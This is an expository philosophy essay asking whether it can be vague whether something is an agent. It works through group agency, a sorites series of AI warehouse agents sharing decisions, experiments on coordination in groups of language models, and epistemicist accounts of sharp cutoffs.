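# Can It Be Vague Whether Something Is an Agent? Hidden Cutoffs, Precisifications and Degrees

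## What it would mean for agency to be vague

In philosophy, an agent is something that has goals and pursues them based on how it takes the world to be. An adult human is the standard example. Many philosophers hold that some groups are also agents, distinct from their members. On this view, a company can try to enter a market, and a state can try to keep a border closed. Other groups, such as the passengers on a bus, are only collections of separate agents. Many groups do not clearly fit either description.

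Suppose six neighbours look after an empty lot. At first each tended a separate patch. Now they share a message thread and a jar of money, and one of them usually does the talking when someone from the city calls. Twice they have voted on what to plant, and the second time two of them planted something else anyway. They have no rule for spending the money, and they have never discussed what they would do if the city sold the lot. Is the garden group a seventh agent, with aims of its own? Neither a flat yes nor a flat no seems right, and observing the neighbours for another month would probably not settle the question.

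The garden group is a borderline case of an agent. A borderline case is one to which a term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the ordinary facts. A term is vague if it allows borderline cases. This definition leaves open why the case is unclear, including whether there is a right answer that nobody can find.

Vague terms also seem to obey a tolerance principle, on which one tiny step never changes whether the term applies. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the ancient version, that taking one grain away from a heap leaves a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* applies the same reasoning to age. A one-day-old human being is a child, and anyone who is a child on one day is still a child on the next, so a human being 36,500 days old (about a century) is a child. The starting point is true and the conclusion is false, so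 the fault must lie in the step from one day to the next. But in classical logic, denying that step means accepting that childhood has an exact last day, which is also hard to believe. The ages in this argument form a sorites series (from the Greek for "heap"), a row of cases that runs from a clear case to a clear non-case, each barely different from its neighbour. One can build such a series for groups by adding shared procedures one at a time.

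### Ignorance, ambiguity, context and degree

Much uncertainty about agents is ordinary ignorance rather than vagueness. An auditor who notices that two trading programs always sell within a second of each other may wonder whether a single controller runs both, and the logs would settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which are unclear only by some particular test, from absolute ones, which no method of inquiry could settle. It can be hard to tell which kind a case is. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though the question of where it begins can seem to have no answer. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, warns against inferring that a question has no definite answer merely because nobody can find one. Puzzlement alone therefore does not show that the garden group is an absolute borderline case.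 The reason to call it one is that the doubt remains however fully one describes the neighbours.

Ambiguity is also different from vagueness. In one sense of the word, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of a client, as an estate agent does. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions, from moral agency, which has to do with intention and inner motivation. A corporation is plainly a legal agent, but whether it is a moral agent is disputed. Two people who disagree about whether a company is an agent may mean different things by the word, and if so, the disagreement ends once they say which sense they mean. Choosing a meaning doesn't settle a borderline case in this way. Someone who announces that "agent" means any group that votes at least twice a year has changed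 the subject. Égré does class vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, but one in which the candidate meanings are very close together, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. Whether or not vagueness is called a kind of ambiguity, the company and the garden group need different treatment.

What counts as an agent varies partly with context. An economist modelling a housing market may treat a married couple as one agent, while a psychologist studying how couples argue about money will treat them as two, and neither is mistaken. Fixing the purpose removes this variation, but borderline cases remain. The economist will still have trouble deciding whether flatmates who pool half their wages count as one agent.

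Finally, vagueness differs from gradability. A property is gradable if things can have more or less of it. A national postal service can pursue its goals through a wider range of upsets than a village chess club can, and may in that respect be more of an agent, but both are clear cases of agents. A gradable property can even have a sharp lower limit, as "bent" arguably applies from the slightest bend upward. Conversely, a term can be vague even if its familiar instances do not differ in degree. Cars, buses and bicycles all seem equally to be vehicles, as Schwitzgebel (2023) observes in *Borderline consciousness*, but a motor home with its wheels off is a borderline vehicle. Vagueness usually depends on an underlying property that varies by degree. Schwitzgebel's model is baldness, where the amount of hair varies smoothly and there is a grey area between people who are bald and people who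 are not.

### What an agent is

Finding out whether agency has a graded basis of this kind requires a definition of agency. The most widely used one in this area comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that List and Pettit give three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. An agent has states that represent how things are (beliefs, or something that does the same job), states that motivate it (desires or goals), and a capacity to process both and act on them, intervening when the world fails to match its goals. Consciousness, language and life are not among the conditions, so groups and machines are candidates for agency.

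List and Pettit's example of an agent is a small robot whose only goal is to set objects on a table upright. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes how its receptors scan the table for bottles, glasses and cups lying on their sides. When the robot detects one, it adjusts its wheels, grip and levers to the object's size, shape, distance and direction, and lifts it. Bad lighting may mislead the robot, and it may knock a bottle off the edge, but in normal conditions it forms accurate representations and acts on them successfully. Pettit contrasts it with a sunflower, which reliably turns to face the sun and so has a purpose in a loose sense. But the sunflower copes with only one narrow kind of change, whereas an agent has to pursue its goal flexibly, in varied circumstances.

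Flexibility comes in degrees. One could restrict the robot so that it rights only bottles, then only bottles within ten centimetres, then only green bottles that have fallen to the left. Somewhere along the way, it would come to resemble the sunflower. Pettit requires flexibility across "what intuitively counts as a significant variety of situations", a standard that doesn't specify an exact number of situations.

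A different approach ties agency to explanation. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that a thing is an agent if treating it as one yields useful and plentiful predictions. List expects many people to find this too dependent on the interpreter. Fourie reports that List regards the agency of firms, courts and states as a real feature of them that we need to make sense of their behaviour. Dennett's test would still leave borderline cases, since "useful" and "plentiful" are vague too.

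For groups, it is hard to say what an agent has that a collection of cooperating people lacks. A collection of agents that is not itself an agent is an aggregate. Pettit uses an example to show that working together is not enough to turn an aggregate into a group agent. People on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Nobody is able or willing to go in alone, so they form a chain and bring the child out. They share a goal and carry out a joint action. One can guess what plan these people would have come up with if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff. But nothing in how the group works determines what it would have done, because the group has no way of working beyond this one episode.

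A corporation, church or club, by contrast, has purposes that outlast any one occasion and procedures for deciding how to pursue them as circumstances and members change. Pettit calls this a plan for making plans. So there is a fact about how a club would respond to a flood or a lost lease, though Pettit allows that this fact is "indeterminate in certain ways". The indeterminacy concerns what a group agent would do, and a group can be undecided on many matters and still clearly be an agent. Its decisions can also differ from those of its members. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* recounts List and Pettit's observation that a procedure for combining individual attitudes can produce a rational outcome that no member prefers.

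For human groups, Pettit adds the condition that members must go along with the group's requirements intentionally, even if unwillingly, like a worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation. Ants and bees can form a colony that behaves like a single agent because each insect follows more or less mechanical routines, but Pettit assumes that people do not combine in that way.

By these standards, the garden group lies between the beach and the club. It has a method for choosing plants but none for spending money, and its members followed the method once, but only half-heartedly the next time. Real groups vary in the same way. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* contrasts a football team of friends and roommates, who mostly just act together, with a large professional team, which often works more like a group agent. It concludes that the two kinds probably lie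 on a spectrum with fuzzy boundaries.

### Whether, how many, and which parts

The question of whether something is an agent is easy to confuse with two others: how many agents there are, and which people or components belong to a given agent.

A company can be a clear case of an agent even when it is unclear who belongs to it. Perhaps nobody can say whether a contractor who has worked there three days a week for nine years is part of it. Similarly, Everest is certainly a mountain, although its foot has no exact edge. The same issue arises with software. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects that people speak of "the AI" as though the phrase referred to a unified thing, when a model often runs inside a larger arrangement of memory systems, schedulers and tools. Someone could be confident that such an arrangement contains an agent and still not know whether the memory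 store is part of the agent or something it uses, like a notebook.

It may also be unclear how many agents there are. Suppose two charities share a board, a budget and most of their staff. There is clearly at least one group agent, but it may be unclear whether there are two. We still expect the count to be a whole number, and *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* remarks that "two and three-quarters" would sound like a joke as the number of persons in a conference room. In the garden, by contrast, there are six agents if the group is not an agent and seven if it is, so the number is uncertain only because the group's status is. An argument that the number of agents must always be definite would therefore bear on whether a group can be a borderline agent, while an argument that every agent must have exact boundaries would not, at least without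 further premises.

### Two ways for "agent" to be unsettled

So far, the question has been how much organisation the garden group needs to be an agent. Schwitzgebel calls this in-betweenness indeterminacy, where a continuum has no settled dividing point. The continuum may have several dimensions. One group might always follow its votes but vote only on plants, while another might deal with every sort of problem but do so unreliably, and nothing settles how to weigh range against reliability.

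Kind indeterminacy occurs when it is unsettled which of several properties a term picks out. Papineau illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Ned Block, about a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Traders introduced a petroleum product that looked like whale oil and served the same purposes. The old word applied to the new oil if it had always referred to anything with the right look and use, but not if it had referred to a substance with a certain chemistry or biological origin. Until then the two properties had gone together, so speakers had never had to choose between them, and Papineau thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether the word applied. The new oil clearly has one of the candidate properties and clearly lacks the other, whereas a borderline case of baldness lies partway along a scale. Papineau is writing about consciousness, which he thinks is vague in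 this way, though several other philosophers think it cannot be vague at all.

"Agent" may suffer from both. Fourie surveys at least three ideas of agency. On one, agency requires inner mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause action. Functionalists look to what a system does: whether it interacts with its surroundings, changes state by itself and adapts. Enactivists tie agency to the organisation of living things, which maintain their own boundaries and have their own conditions of survival. Ordinary adult humans satisfy all three, so nobody had to choose between them when talking about human agents, but we do have to choose when we ask whether companies and AI systems are agents. The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation's decision structure turns the acts of individuals into acts of the corporation. Manuel Velasquez replied that only beings with conscious minds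 literally have intentions, and that corporations have them only "as if". Enactivists have likewise concluded that current large language models are not agents, whatever the models can do.

With a constitution, a treasurer and a habit of obeying its own votes, the garden group would be as clear a case as any club. That would not persuade Velasquez, who would say the same of the best-run corporation in the world. It is less certain whether such disputes are like the whale-oil case, since each side can insist that "agent" always meant the property it favours. Some support for the comparison comes from Pacherie (2026), who notes in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to treat human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes simpler forms of agency hard to account for. If people learned the word "agent" from human examples, its application to other cases could well be unsettled.

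Adopting List and Pettit's conditions sets most of the kind question aside by stipulation. In-betweenness remains, because their conditions have borderline cases too. Three accounts of vagueness offer competing explanations of these cases. Epistemicists hold that "agent" has a sharp cutoff that we cannot know, so the garden group either is or is not an agent, but we do not know which. Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable ways of making the word exact, and that "the garden group is an agent" is true only if it is true on all of them. Degree theorists hold that the sentence can be partly true, with a value between 0 (plainly false) and 1 (plainly true).

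## Turning separate agents into one by small steps

AI agents are a better example for building a sorites series than the garden group, which is too untidy. A designer can change how AI agents work together one item at a time.

Suppose 100 AI agents each run a small warehouse for a different owner. Every week each agent faces the same 100 kinds of decision, such as how much packing tape to order, which carrier to use for glassware and when to clean the loading bay. The agents settle c of these kinds by one shared procedure and the rest separately. At c = 0 each agent decides everything separately, and together they are an aggregate, like the passengers on a bus. At c = 100 they settle everything by the shared procedure, which keeps a common record of goals, stock levels and past rulings, gathers reports from all 100 agents, issues rulings that they all follow and replaces rulings that work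 out badly. The group now has representations, goals and a way of acting on both, so it meets List and Pettit's conditions for an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) draws a similar contrast between a synchronised team and a random assortment of individuals.

The number c is a crude measure of coupling, the extent to which members settle their decisions jointly. The case at c = 100 is clear only if the agents use a good procedure. A separate majority vote on each question would not be good enough. Suppose the agents should switch to a new carrier only if it is both reliable and cheap. About a third of them think it is both, another third think it is reliable but expensive, and the rest think it is cheap but unreliable. Two-thirds then vote that the carrier is reliable, two-thirds that it is cheap, and two-thirds against switching. In *Group Agency*, an encyclopedia entry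 that shares its title with List and Pettit's book, Shussett explains that List and Pettit use such problems to show that a rational group needs a more sophisticated way to combine its members' views. The warehouse procedure avoids the problem because the agents vote only on the reasons and derive the decision from those votes.

### The argument, premise by premise

The sorites argument about the warehouses runs as follows:

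1. At c = 0, the hundred are not a group agent.
2. For every number n from 0 to 99, if the hundred are not a group agent at c = n, they are not a group agent at c = n + 1.
3. Therefore, at c = 100, the hundred are not a group agent.

The first premise is hard to deny, since at c = 0 the agents have nothing in common except the kind of work they do. The second is the tolerance principle applied to groups. Suppose that at c = 41 the agents are not a group agent, and they then start to choose their cleaning days together. It would be odd if that change made them a group agent. But a hundred such steps lead from c = 0 to c = 100, and the conclusion that the agents are still not a group agent there is false.

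The argument also works backwards. At c = 100 the hundred are a group agent, and handing one kind of decision back to the individual agents never seems to change that, so they are still a group agent at c = 0. Both arguments start from a true premise and take the same small steps, but their conclusions about the cases in between cannot both be right.

The second premise looks like the weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the logician George Boolos with noticing that such a premise has absurd consequences of its own, however small the steps are. Here it implies that if the hundred are not a group agent when they share no decisions, they are not one when they share all of them, which nobody would accept if asked directly. Yet in classical logic, rejecting the premise implies, as it did for childhood, that there is a sharp cutoff. For some n, going from n to n + 1 shared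 decisions turns the hundred into a group agent. The three accounts of vagueness disagree about how to interpret this result.

Some of the steps may be large. Sharing decisions about money seems to matter more than sharing decisions about tape, so one might expect the group agent to appear when the agents pool their budgets. A designer could divide that step too, though, by letting the procedure handle purchases under $10, then under $20, and so on. The order of the steps is also arbitrary. At c = 50, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 of the 100 kinds of decision the agents share, and some of these sets may make a better case for a group agent than others. A sharp cutoff could therefore fall at different values of c, depending on the order of the steps.

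### A series that only adds agents

A group's size is not what makes it an agent, so we can't build the series by adding members one at a time, the way a heap grows grain by grain.

Suppose c stays at 0 while the number of warehouse agents grows from two to a million. The aggregate becomes very large, but no group agent even seems to appear. Now suppose we start with five agents at c = 100, a clear case of a group agent. If each newcomer joins the shared procedure and the procedure still works, the group remains an agent, as a company does when it hires. If the newcomers stay outside the procedure, the original five are still a group agent. None of these series runs from a clear non-case to a clear case, so none of them supports a sorites argument.

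Growth can also weaken a group. Shussett notes that a group's claim to agency depends less on its size than on its structure and how its members interact, and cites the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's observation that it is often harder for larger groups to meet the conditions for agency. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) draws on a similar principle from the study of complex systems, that emergence depends on structure, not just scale. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) provides some direct evidence from 600 simulations in which copies of two Qwen3 language models had to agree on a number. No agent was trying to sabotage the others. Groups of four reached a valid consensus in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in only 33.3%. A small change to the prompt also made a difference. When it no longer mentioned possible saboteurs,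 the larger model's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4%.

If growth weakens a group enough, adding members can produce a sorites series, but the series starts with a group agent and ends with an aggregate. The extra members matter only because they loosen the coupling, which c varies directly.

### Measured thresholds in groups of language models

Perhaps real groups change abruptly at some size or level of coupling, and we could find where by experiment. Researchers have reported several such thresholds in groups of language-model agents.

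De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each copy of a language model one of two arbitrary opinions. One copy at a time then saw a list of the others' opinions and chose again. Let m be the average opinion, which runs from −1 when everyone holds one opinion to +1 when everyone holds the other. For all but one of the ten models, the probability of choosing the "+1" opinion was close to

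P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here β is the "majority force". If β is 0, each agent chooses between the two options at random, and if β is very large, each agent follows even a slight majority. For most models β fell as groups grew. Full agreement became practically unreachable once β dropped below about ½ log N, where N is the number of agents. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached this point at 1,000.

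Coordination changes gradually across these seemingly sharp boundaries. In the formula, the average opinion settles at a value m* for which m* = tanh(βm*). Up to β = 1 the only solution is 0, an even split. Above 1 the group leans one way, and the lean grows continuously from zero as β rises. At β = 1.01, m* is about 0.17, a split of roughly 58 to 42. At β = 1.1 the split is about 75 to 25, and at β = 2 about 98 to 2. De Marzo and colleagues accordingly describe a regime of partial coordination between none and full. The even split stops being stable at exactly β = 1, but a group just past that point behaves almost like one just before it.

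The limits also depend on the model and on how the prompt presents the group's opinions. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with newer models and found no finite limit for three of them, including Claude Opus 4.8. For GPT-4o, Itkin used β = 1 as the threshold and put the limit near 900. That limit disappeared when the prompt included a count of how many agents held each opinion, because the model had been unable to identify a slight majority in a long list. Itkin adds that random fluctuations in a finite group smooth out the transition that the equation describes.

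Size can also have the opposite effect. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that met in pairs, earned points for choosing the same word, and remembered only their last five meetings. Larger groups settled on one particular word more reliably. With one pair of words, simulated GPT-4o groups settled on the favoured word in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and 100% (to three figures) with 1,000. The outcome was certain above some size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words.

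All these thresholds concern agreement, which is a poor guide to coupling because copies of a model can agree through a shared preference without influencing one another. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two by placing copies of a model on a grid, where each copy saw its four neighbours' answers and then answered yes or no. De Nobili estimated how strongly each answer depended on the neighbours and on the model's own preference for one word. The preference dominated in all three small models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest randomness setting, the estimated strength was 2.8 for the preference and 0.35 for each neighbour's influence. As randomness increased, agreement faded smoothly, without a genuine phase transition.

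Agents can even produce useful order without a shared procedure. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) describes a task in which 81 agents on a grid each had to take a role different from their neighbours'. They had no memory and could not send messages, but each could roll a die whose weights it set itself. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents reached an arrangement without conflicts in 22 rounds from one starting point and 34 from another, while groups of three other models got stuck with 17 to 22 conflicts. An observer might take a successful group for one agent with a plan, but by the standard of the warehouse example its c is 0.

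Some sharp cutoffs in this research come from the researchers' own definitions. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages about mathematics problems and political statements, and found three broad regimes: indifference, polarization and consensus. In their fitted model, the communities lay below a critical "social temperature", where agents build up conviction. El and colleagues classified a community as split if its average opinion fell within a band they chose around zero. With a slightly wider band, some communities with a narrow majority would have counted as split.

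None of these experiments raised the number of jointly settled decisions step by step. A group that reliably agrees on one arbitrary word has shown at most c = 1, which is much less than having goals and acting on them.

### Whether a sudden change would supply a cutoff

Future experiments may well find abrupt changes as coupling increases, and the warehouse series could contain one. Suppose the 63rd kind of decision the agents share is what else to share. The procedure might then take over the remaining 37 kinds within a day. In practice there would be no stable groups between c = 63 and c = 100, and the hundred might go from a doubtful case of a single agent to a clear one almost at once.

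*Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* discusses a general version of this idea, which it calls the Phase Transition View. Minds might merge suddenly as the links between them multiply, much as water cools with little visible change and then freezes, or a beam bends a little more with each added weight and then snaps. The paper grants that this is possible but says there is no reason to expect such a jump in every series, or to expect each jump to fall exactly at the boundary between one mind and many. In the warehouses, a designer could prevent the jump by not letting the procedure extend its own reach, and could then leave the group at c = 64 or c = 80.

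Even an abrupt change at the point where separate agents become one would not give "agent" a sharp cutoff. A lottery winner can go from poor to rich in one evening without ever being a borderline case of either, but "rich" is still vague because other people get rich slowly. Similarly, an abrupt change could remove the borderline cases from one series of groups, but "agent" would remain vague as long as some other possible series had them. The change would still be worth knowing about, because it would mean that we are rarely in doubt about groups of that kind.

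### Four verdicts on a series

Philosophers of consciousness have studied series like this one more closely than philosophers of group agency have. In a case due to Luke Roelofs, two separate conscious brains are joined one neural connection at a time until they form a single subject of experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, describe four possible views of the case. The number of subjects may stay the same, there may never have been any subjects, the number may change suddenly at some step, or it may change without any sharp point. For a series that leads from no subject to one, the corresponding views are that a subject is present throughout, that there is never a subject, that a subject comes into existence at a sharp point, or that it does so without a sharp point.

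Roelofs gives the first answer, holding that every collection of concrete things is a conscious subject. Joining the brains therefore does not create a new subject, although there is no exact moment at which two *intelligent* subjects become one. The equivalent view about agency would count the warehouse agents as a group agent even at c = 0, and the passengers on the bus as one too. This view avoids the paradox by denying the first premise, but it also gives up the distinction between group agents and aggregates, which was the reason for having the term "group agent".

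The second answer has more support for group agency than for consciousness. Shussett describes the view of the philosopher Seumas Miller, who reserves "intention" for what an agent believes it can bring about by acting alone, and explains joint action by the ends that individuals share. Someone who concludes from this that there are no group agents can accept the sorites argument and its conclusion, but still has to say when an individual is an agent. The same problem arises without a group if we remove, one by one, the situations that Pettit's table-tidying robot can handle.

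Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject the third answer for conscious subjects. The difference between one subject and two seems enormous, and they find it hard to believe that a single extra connection could produce it. They also point out that a defender of sudden change must make the strong claim that no possible way of joining any two subjects passes through an unclear stage. The first argument is weaker for agency. If a cutoff falls between c = 49 and c = 50, the two groups may still differ as little as two men whose hair differs by one strand, only one of whom is, strictly speaking, bald. Epistemicists think that all vague words have such cutoffs, and the case for indeterminacy in the earlier paper on group minds explicitly assumes that they are wrong.

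That leaves a change with no sharp point, which is what Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept. It can mean two different things.

### Intermediate and indeterminate numbers

The number of subjects in a system is intermediate if it is a definite value between whole numbers, such as exactly 0.3589. It is indeterminate if nothing settles which number is right, so the system is neither determinately zero subjects nor determinately one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson illustrate intermediate numbers with the theory that information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" broadcasts it to many mental processes. Suppose a workspace of size 1,000 yields no subject and a workspace of size 2,000 yields exactly one. If every size in between is definitely intermediate, a workspace of size 1,500 might count as half a subject, although the number need not rise in a straight line. If those cases are indeterminate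 instead, the set {0, 1} describes them better, with no fact about which member is correct.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue only that at least one of these things can happen. They report that other philosophers tend to find indeterminacy easier to accept than fractional subjects, and they admit that it is unclear what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. The same distinction applies at c = 50, where saying that the hundred are half a group agent gives a definite amount, while saying that it is indeterminate whether they are a group agent gives no amount.

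When a system has many parts, a single intermediate number of subjects can mislead. Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe an AI system in orbit linked to 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. If the robots only relay what their cameras see and the orbiting computer does all the thinking, there is plausibly one subject with 200 bodies. If every part thinks for itself and they exchange only brief messages, there are plausibly 201 subjects. Their earlier paper describes cases in between. When sixteen robots in a platoon judge a field of flowers to be 50% blue and four judge it to be 70% blue, the orbiting computer may go with the majority or take a weighted average of 54%. When a robot plans to pick one flower and the orbiting computer plans for it to pick another, the stronger signal wins, regardless of its source. With enough of these exchanges, it is unclear whether the parts are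 talking to one another or thinking as parts of one mind. Calling the result 101 subjects would wrongly suggest something like a gathering of 101 people. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that a map of how closely each part is connected to the others might describe it better than any number.

### Why integrated information theory gives whole numbers

One exception to their argument is integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues, which always yields a whole number of conscious subjects. The theory assigns each system a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures roughly how much the system as a whole shapes its own states beyond what its parts do separately. Φ comes in degrees, but the theory adds that among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Conscious systems therefore never overlap, so one can count them separately.

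Suppose that each of Roelofs's two brains has a Φ of 10. While the joined pair has a Φ of 9.9, each brain is a separate subject. If one more connection raises the pair's Φ to 10.1, the whole replaces them as the only subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find this implausible, because a tiny difference in structure can make an arbitrarily large difference to the number of subjects.

The example also shows that a count can be precise even when it depends on something that comes in degrees. A theory of agency could get whole numbers in the same way, with a rule that only the most tightly coupled of any overlapping candidates is an agent. List and Pettit's theory has no such rule, and it would be hard to add one, because a company and its accountant overlap and are both agents.

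### Counting agents

Schwitzgebel and Nelson choose the hardest version of their question by defining a conscious subject as only a bundle of experiences that occur together. They note that their conclusion is easier to defend if being a subject also involves memory, values or nonconscious processing, since these can plainly be shared in part. Agency depends on features of this kind, so their reasons for expecting unclear cases apply to agents at least as well as to subjects. One of the main objections they face, that nobody can imagine what it would be like to be 7/8 of a subject, does not apply to agents, because a group can be an agent without there being anything it is like to be that group.

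As Roelofs's brains join, however, two subjects give way to one, whereas a group agent usually exists alongside its members, so the warehouse series seems to lead from 100 agents to 101. The earlier paper also allows for this kind of count. It mentions that the orbiting system might have 202 minds, counting one for each robot, one for the orbiting computer and one for the whole. But the warehouse agents may no longer be separate agents at c = 100, when none of them has any decision left to make alone. Shussett reports the philosopher Carol Rovane's view that when a group becomes a rational agent, its members undergo "rational fragmentation", because some of their points of view now belong to the group. If the members lose their agency altogether, the series ends with one agent. In the middle of the series, it may then be unclear both whether the group has become an agent and whether its members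 have stopped being agents, and the two need not become clear at the same step.

Overlap also affects group agents differently from subjects of experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine two alien brains that share one faint experience out of a million, and count them as two subjects. If the brains share a million experiences and differ in only two, there is plausibly one slightly disunified subject, and between these extremes the number is unclear. Sharing members does not merge group agents in this way. A town's library committee and parks committee can have the same nine members and still be two group agents, with separate budgets and aims that sometimes conflict. A shared way of deciding would merge them. If the nine began to settle library and park questions together, one kind of question at a time, it could become unclear whether there was one committee or two, even though everyone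 knew exactly who belonged to each.

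## Epistemicism: a sharp cutoff that nobody can know

Epistemicists treat all vagueness as ignorance of where a sharp cutoff lies. The view's best-known defenders are the philosophers Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, describes borderline cases as "unavoidable ignorance for a special sort of reason".

On this view, the sorites argument is easy to answer because its second premise is false, and classical logic can stay as it is. Wright (1994), a firm opponent, counts this as an attraction in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, but calls the view "bizarre-seeming". Its defenders therefore have to show that there is a cutoff and explain why nobody can find it.

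### Why there might have to be a cutoff

The obvious alternative is a gap. Perhaps at c = 50 it is neither true that the hundred are a group agent nor true that they are not. Williamson argues that nobody can say this without self-contradiction. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, set out his argument, which runs as follows if P is the sentence "The hundred are a group agent", said at c = 50:

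1. Neither "P" nor "not P" is true.
2. "P" is true if and only if P, and "not P" is true if and only if not P.
3. Therefore, it is not the case that either P or not P.
4. Therefore, not P, and also not not P.

Line 1 is the claim that there is a gap. Line 2 applies the disquotational principle, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Line 3 uses line 2 to replace the two claims about truth in line 1. Line 4, which is a contradiction, follows because denying that either of two things holds means denying both. If the argument works, there is no gap at c = 50 or anywhere else, and classical logic then requires a sharp cutoff somewhere in the series.

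Believers in gaps usually reject line 2. They say that if P is neither true nor false, the sentence "'P' is true" is false, so the two sides of line 2 don't match. Wright suggests that they can accept a weaker principle, that whenever one side is true the other is too. But the argument gets from line 1 to line 3 by swapping the two sides after a "not", and the weaker principle doesn't justify that swap. Pelletier and Stainton reach a similar result by giving borderline sentences a third truth value, and conclude that line 2 already assumes what Williamson wants to prove.

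*Model-theoretic Vagueness vs. Epistemic Vagueness* (Kennedy 2006) summarizes Williamson's reply, which contrasts borderline sentences with sentences that are neither true nor false. If there is no thirteenth planet, it makes no sense to say that we could see the thirteenth planet if the air were clearer. But even if the earth is a borderline case of being close to the sun, it makes sense to say that it would be close if it orbited between Venus and Mercury. Likewise, at c = 50 it makes sense to say that the hundred would be a group agent if they shared forty more kinds of decision. This shows that borderline sentences have a meaning, but it is less clear that anything with a meaning must be true or false.

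Wright objects instead that a borderline case need not involve a gap. Suppose a hiring committee decides to interview Jones and to interview nobody without a doctorate, and then adjourns. Nothing yet settles whether the committee will interview Dr Smith, but it would be wrong to conclude that Smith is excluded. Wright thinks borderline cases are open in this way, so one person may call the hundred a group agent at c = 50 and another may deny it without either making a mistake. Someone who holds this view never asserts line 1, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

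Sorensen has a separate argument, which Wright also reconstructs. Suppose two identical sets of a hundred warehouses extend their shared procedure smoothly and at the same rate, but one set starts a minute earlier. It seems that the set that starts first must also become a group agent first. If so, at some moment the early set is already a group agent and the late set is not, although they differ by only one minute's progress. The same reasoning applies however short the head start is, so "group agent" must have an exact threshold. Wright replies that starting first guarantees finishing first only when the finish is at least as precise as the start. "Is a group agent" is less precise than "has begun to share decisions", which is close to exact, so a tiny head start may make no definite difference to which set becomes a group agent first.

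Neither argument forces anyone to accept a cutoff, though the first makes gaps harder to defend. In *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing*, Iacona reports that Williamson himself concludes that either classical logic fails, the disquotational principle fails, or vagueness is a matter of knowledge. Iacona thinks we can keep both the logic and the principle without accepting epistemicism.

### Why nobody could find it

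Williamson explains our ignorance of the cutoff by the way meaning depends on use. If people had used "bald" slightly differently, the standard for being bald would have been slightly different. Domosławski (2022) calls this semantic plasticity and treats it as the central component of epistemicism. Similarly, if a few more lawyers had been generous in calling partnerships agents, the cutoff for "group agent" might have been one shared decision lower. Nobody can survey all the relevant uses or work out their combined effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Williamson's comparison with long-range weather forecasting, where the flap of a butterfly's wings can determine whether a distant tornado occurs.

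The other part of the explanation is Williamson's view that we know something only if we could not easily have been wrong about it. Someone who glances at a crowd of 901 people and thinks "more than 900" is right only by luck, since the crowd would have looked the same with five fewer people. With 1,500 people in the crowd, the same glance gives knowledge. This requirement leads to a margin-for-error principle: if someone knows that a term applies to one case, it also applies to every sufficiently similar case.

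Suppose that the hundred are a group agent exactly when c is 53 or more, and that knowledge requires a margin of 10. Then we can know that they are a group agent only if they would still be one with ten fewer shared decisions. This condition holds at c = 63, because they are an agent at 53, but fails at c = 62, because they are not an agent at 52. Similarly, we can know that they are not a group agent only if they would still not be one with ten more shared decisions, which is true up to c = 42.

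| Kinds of decision shared | Are the hundred a group agent? | Can we know? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 42 | No | Yes |
| 43 to 52 | No | No |
| 53 to 62 | Yes | No |
| 63 to 100 | Yes | Yes |

The twenty values from 43 to 62 are the borderline cases. The designer can read c off the procedure's settings, so these cases are not unclear because c is hard to measure. Williamson distinguishes two ways a belief might easily have been false. The facts could have been slightly different, or the words could have had a slightly different meaning. In standard borderline cases, the second possibility blocks knowledge. With a margin of 10, people could easily have used "group agent" in a way that put the cutoff anywhere from 43 to 63. At c = 62 the sentence "The hundred are a group agent" is true, but with a cutoff of 63 it would have been false, and speakers would not have noticed the difference.

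This also explains why the tolerance principle is so tempting. To identify the cutoff, someone would have to know that the hundred are not an agent at 52 and that they are one at 53, and the margin rules out knowing either. We therefore never find a step that makes the difference, and can easily but wrongly conclude that there is none.

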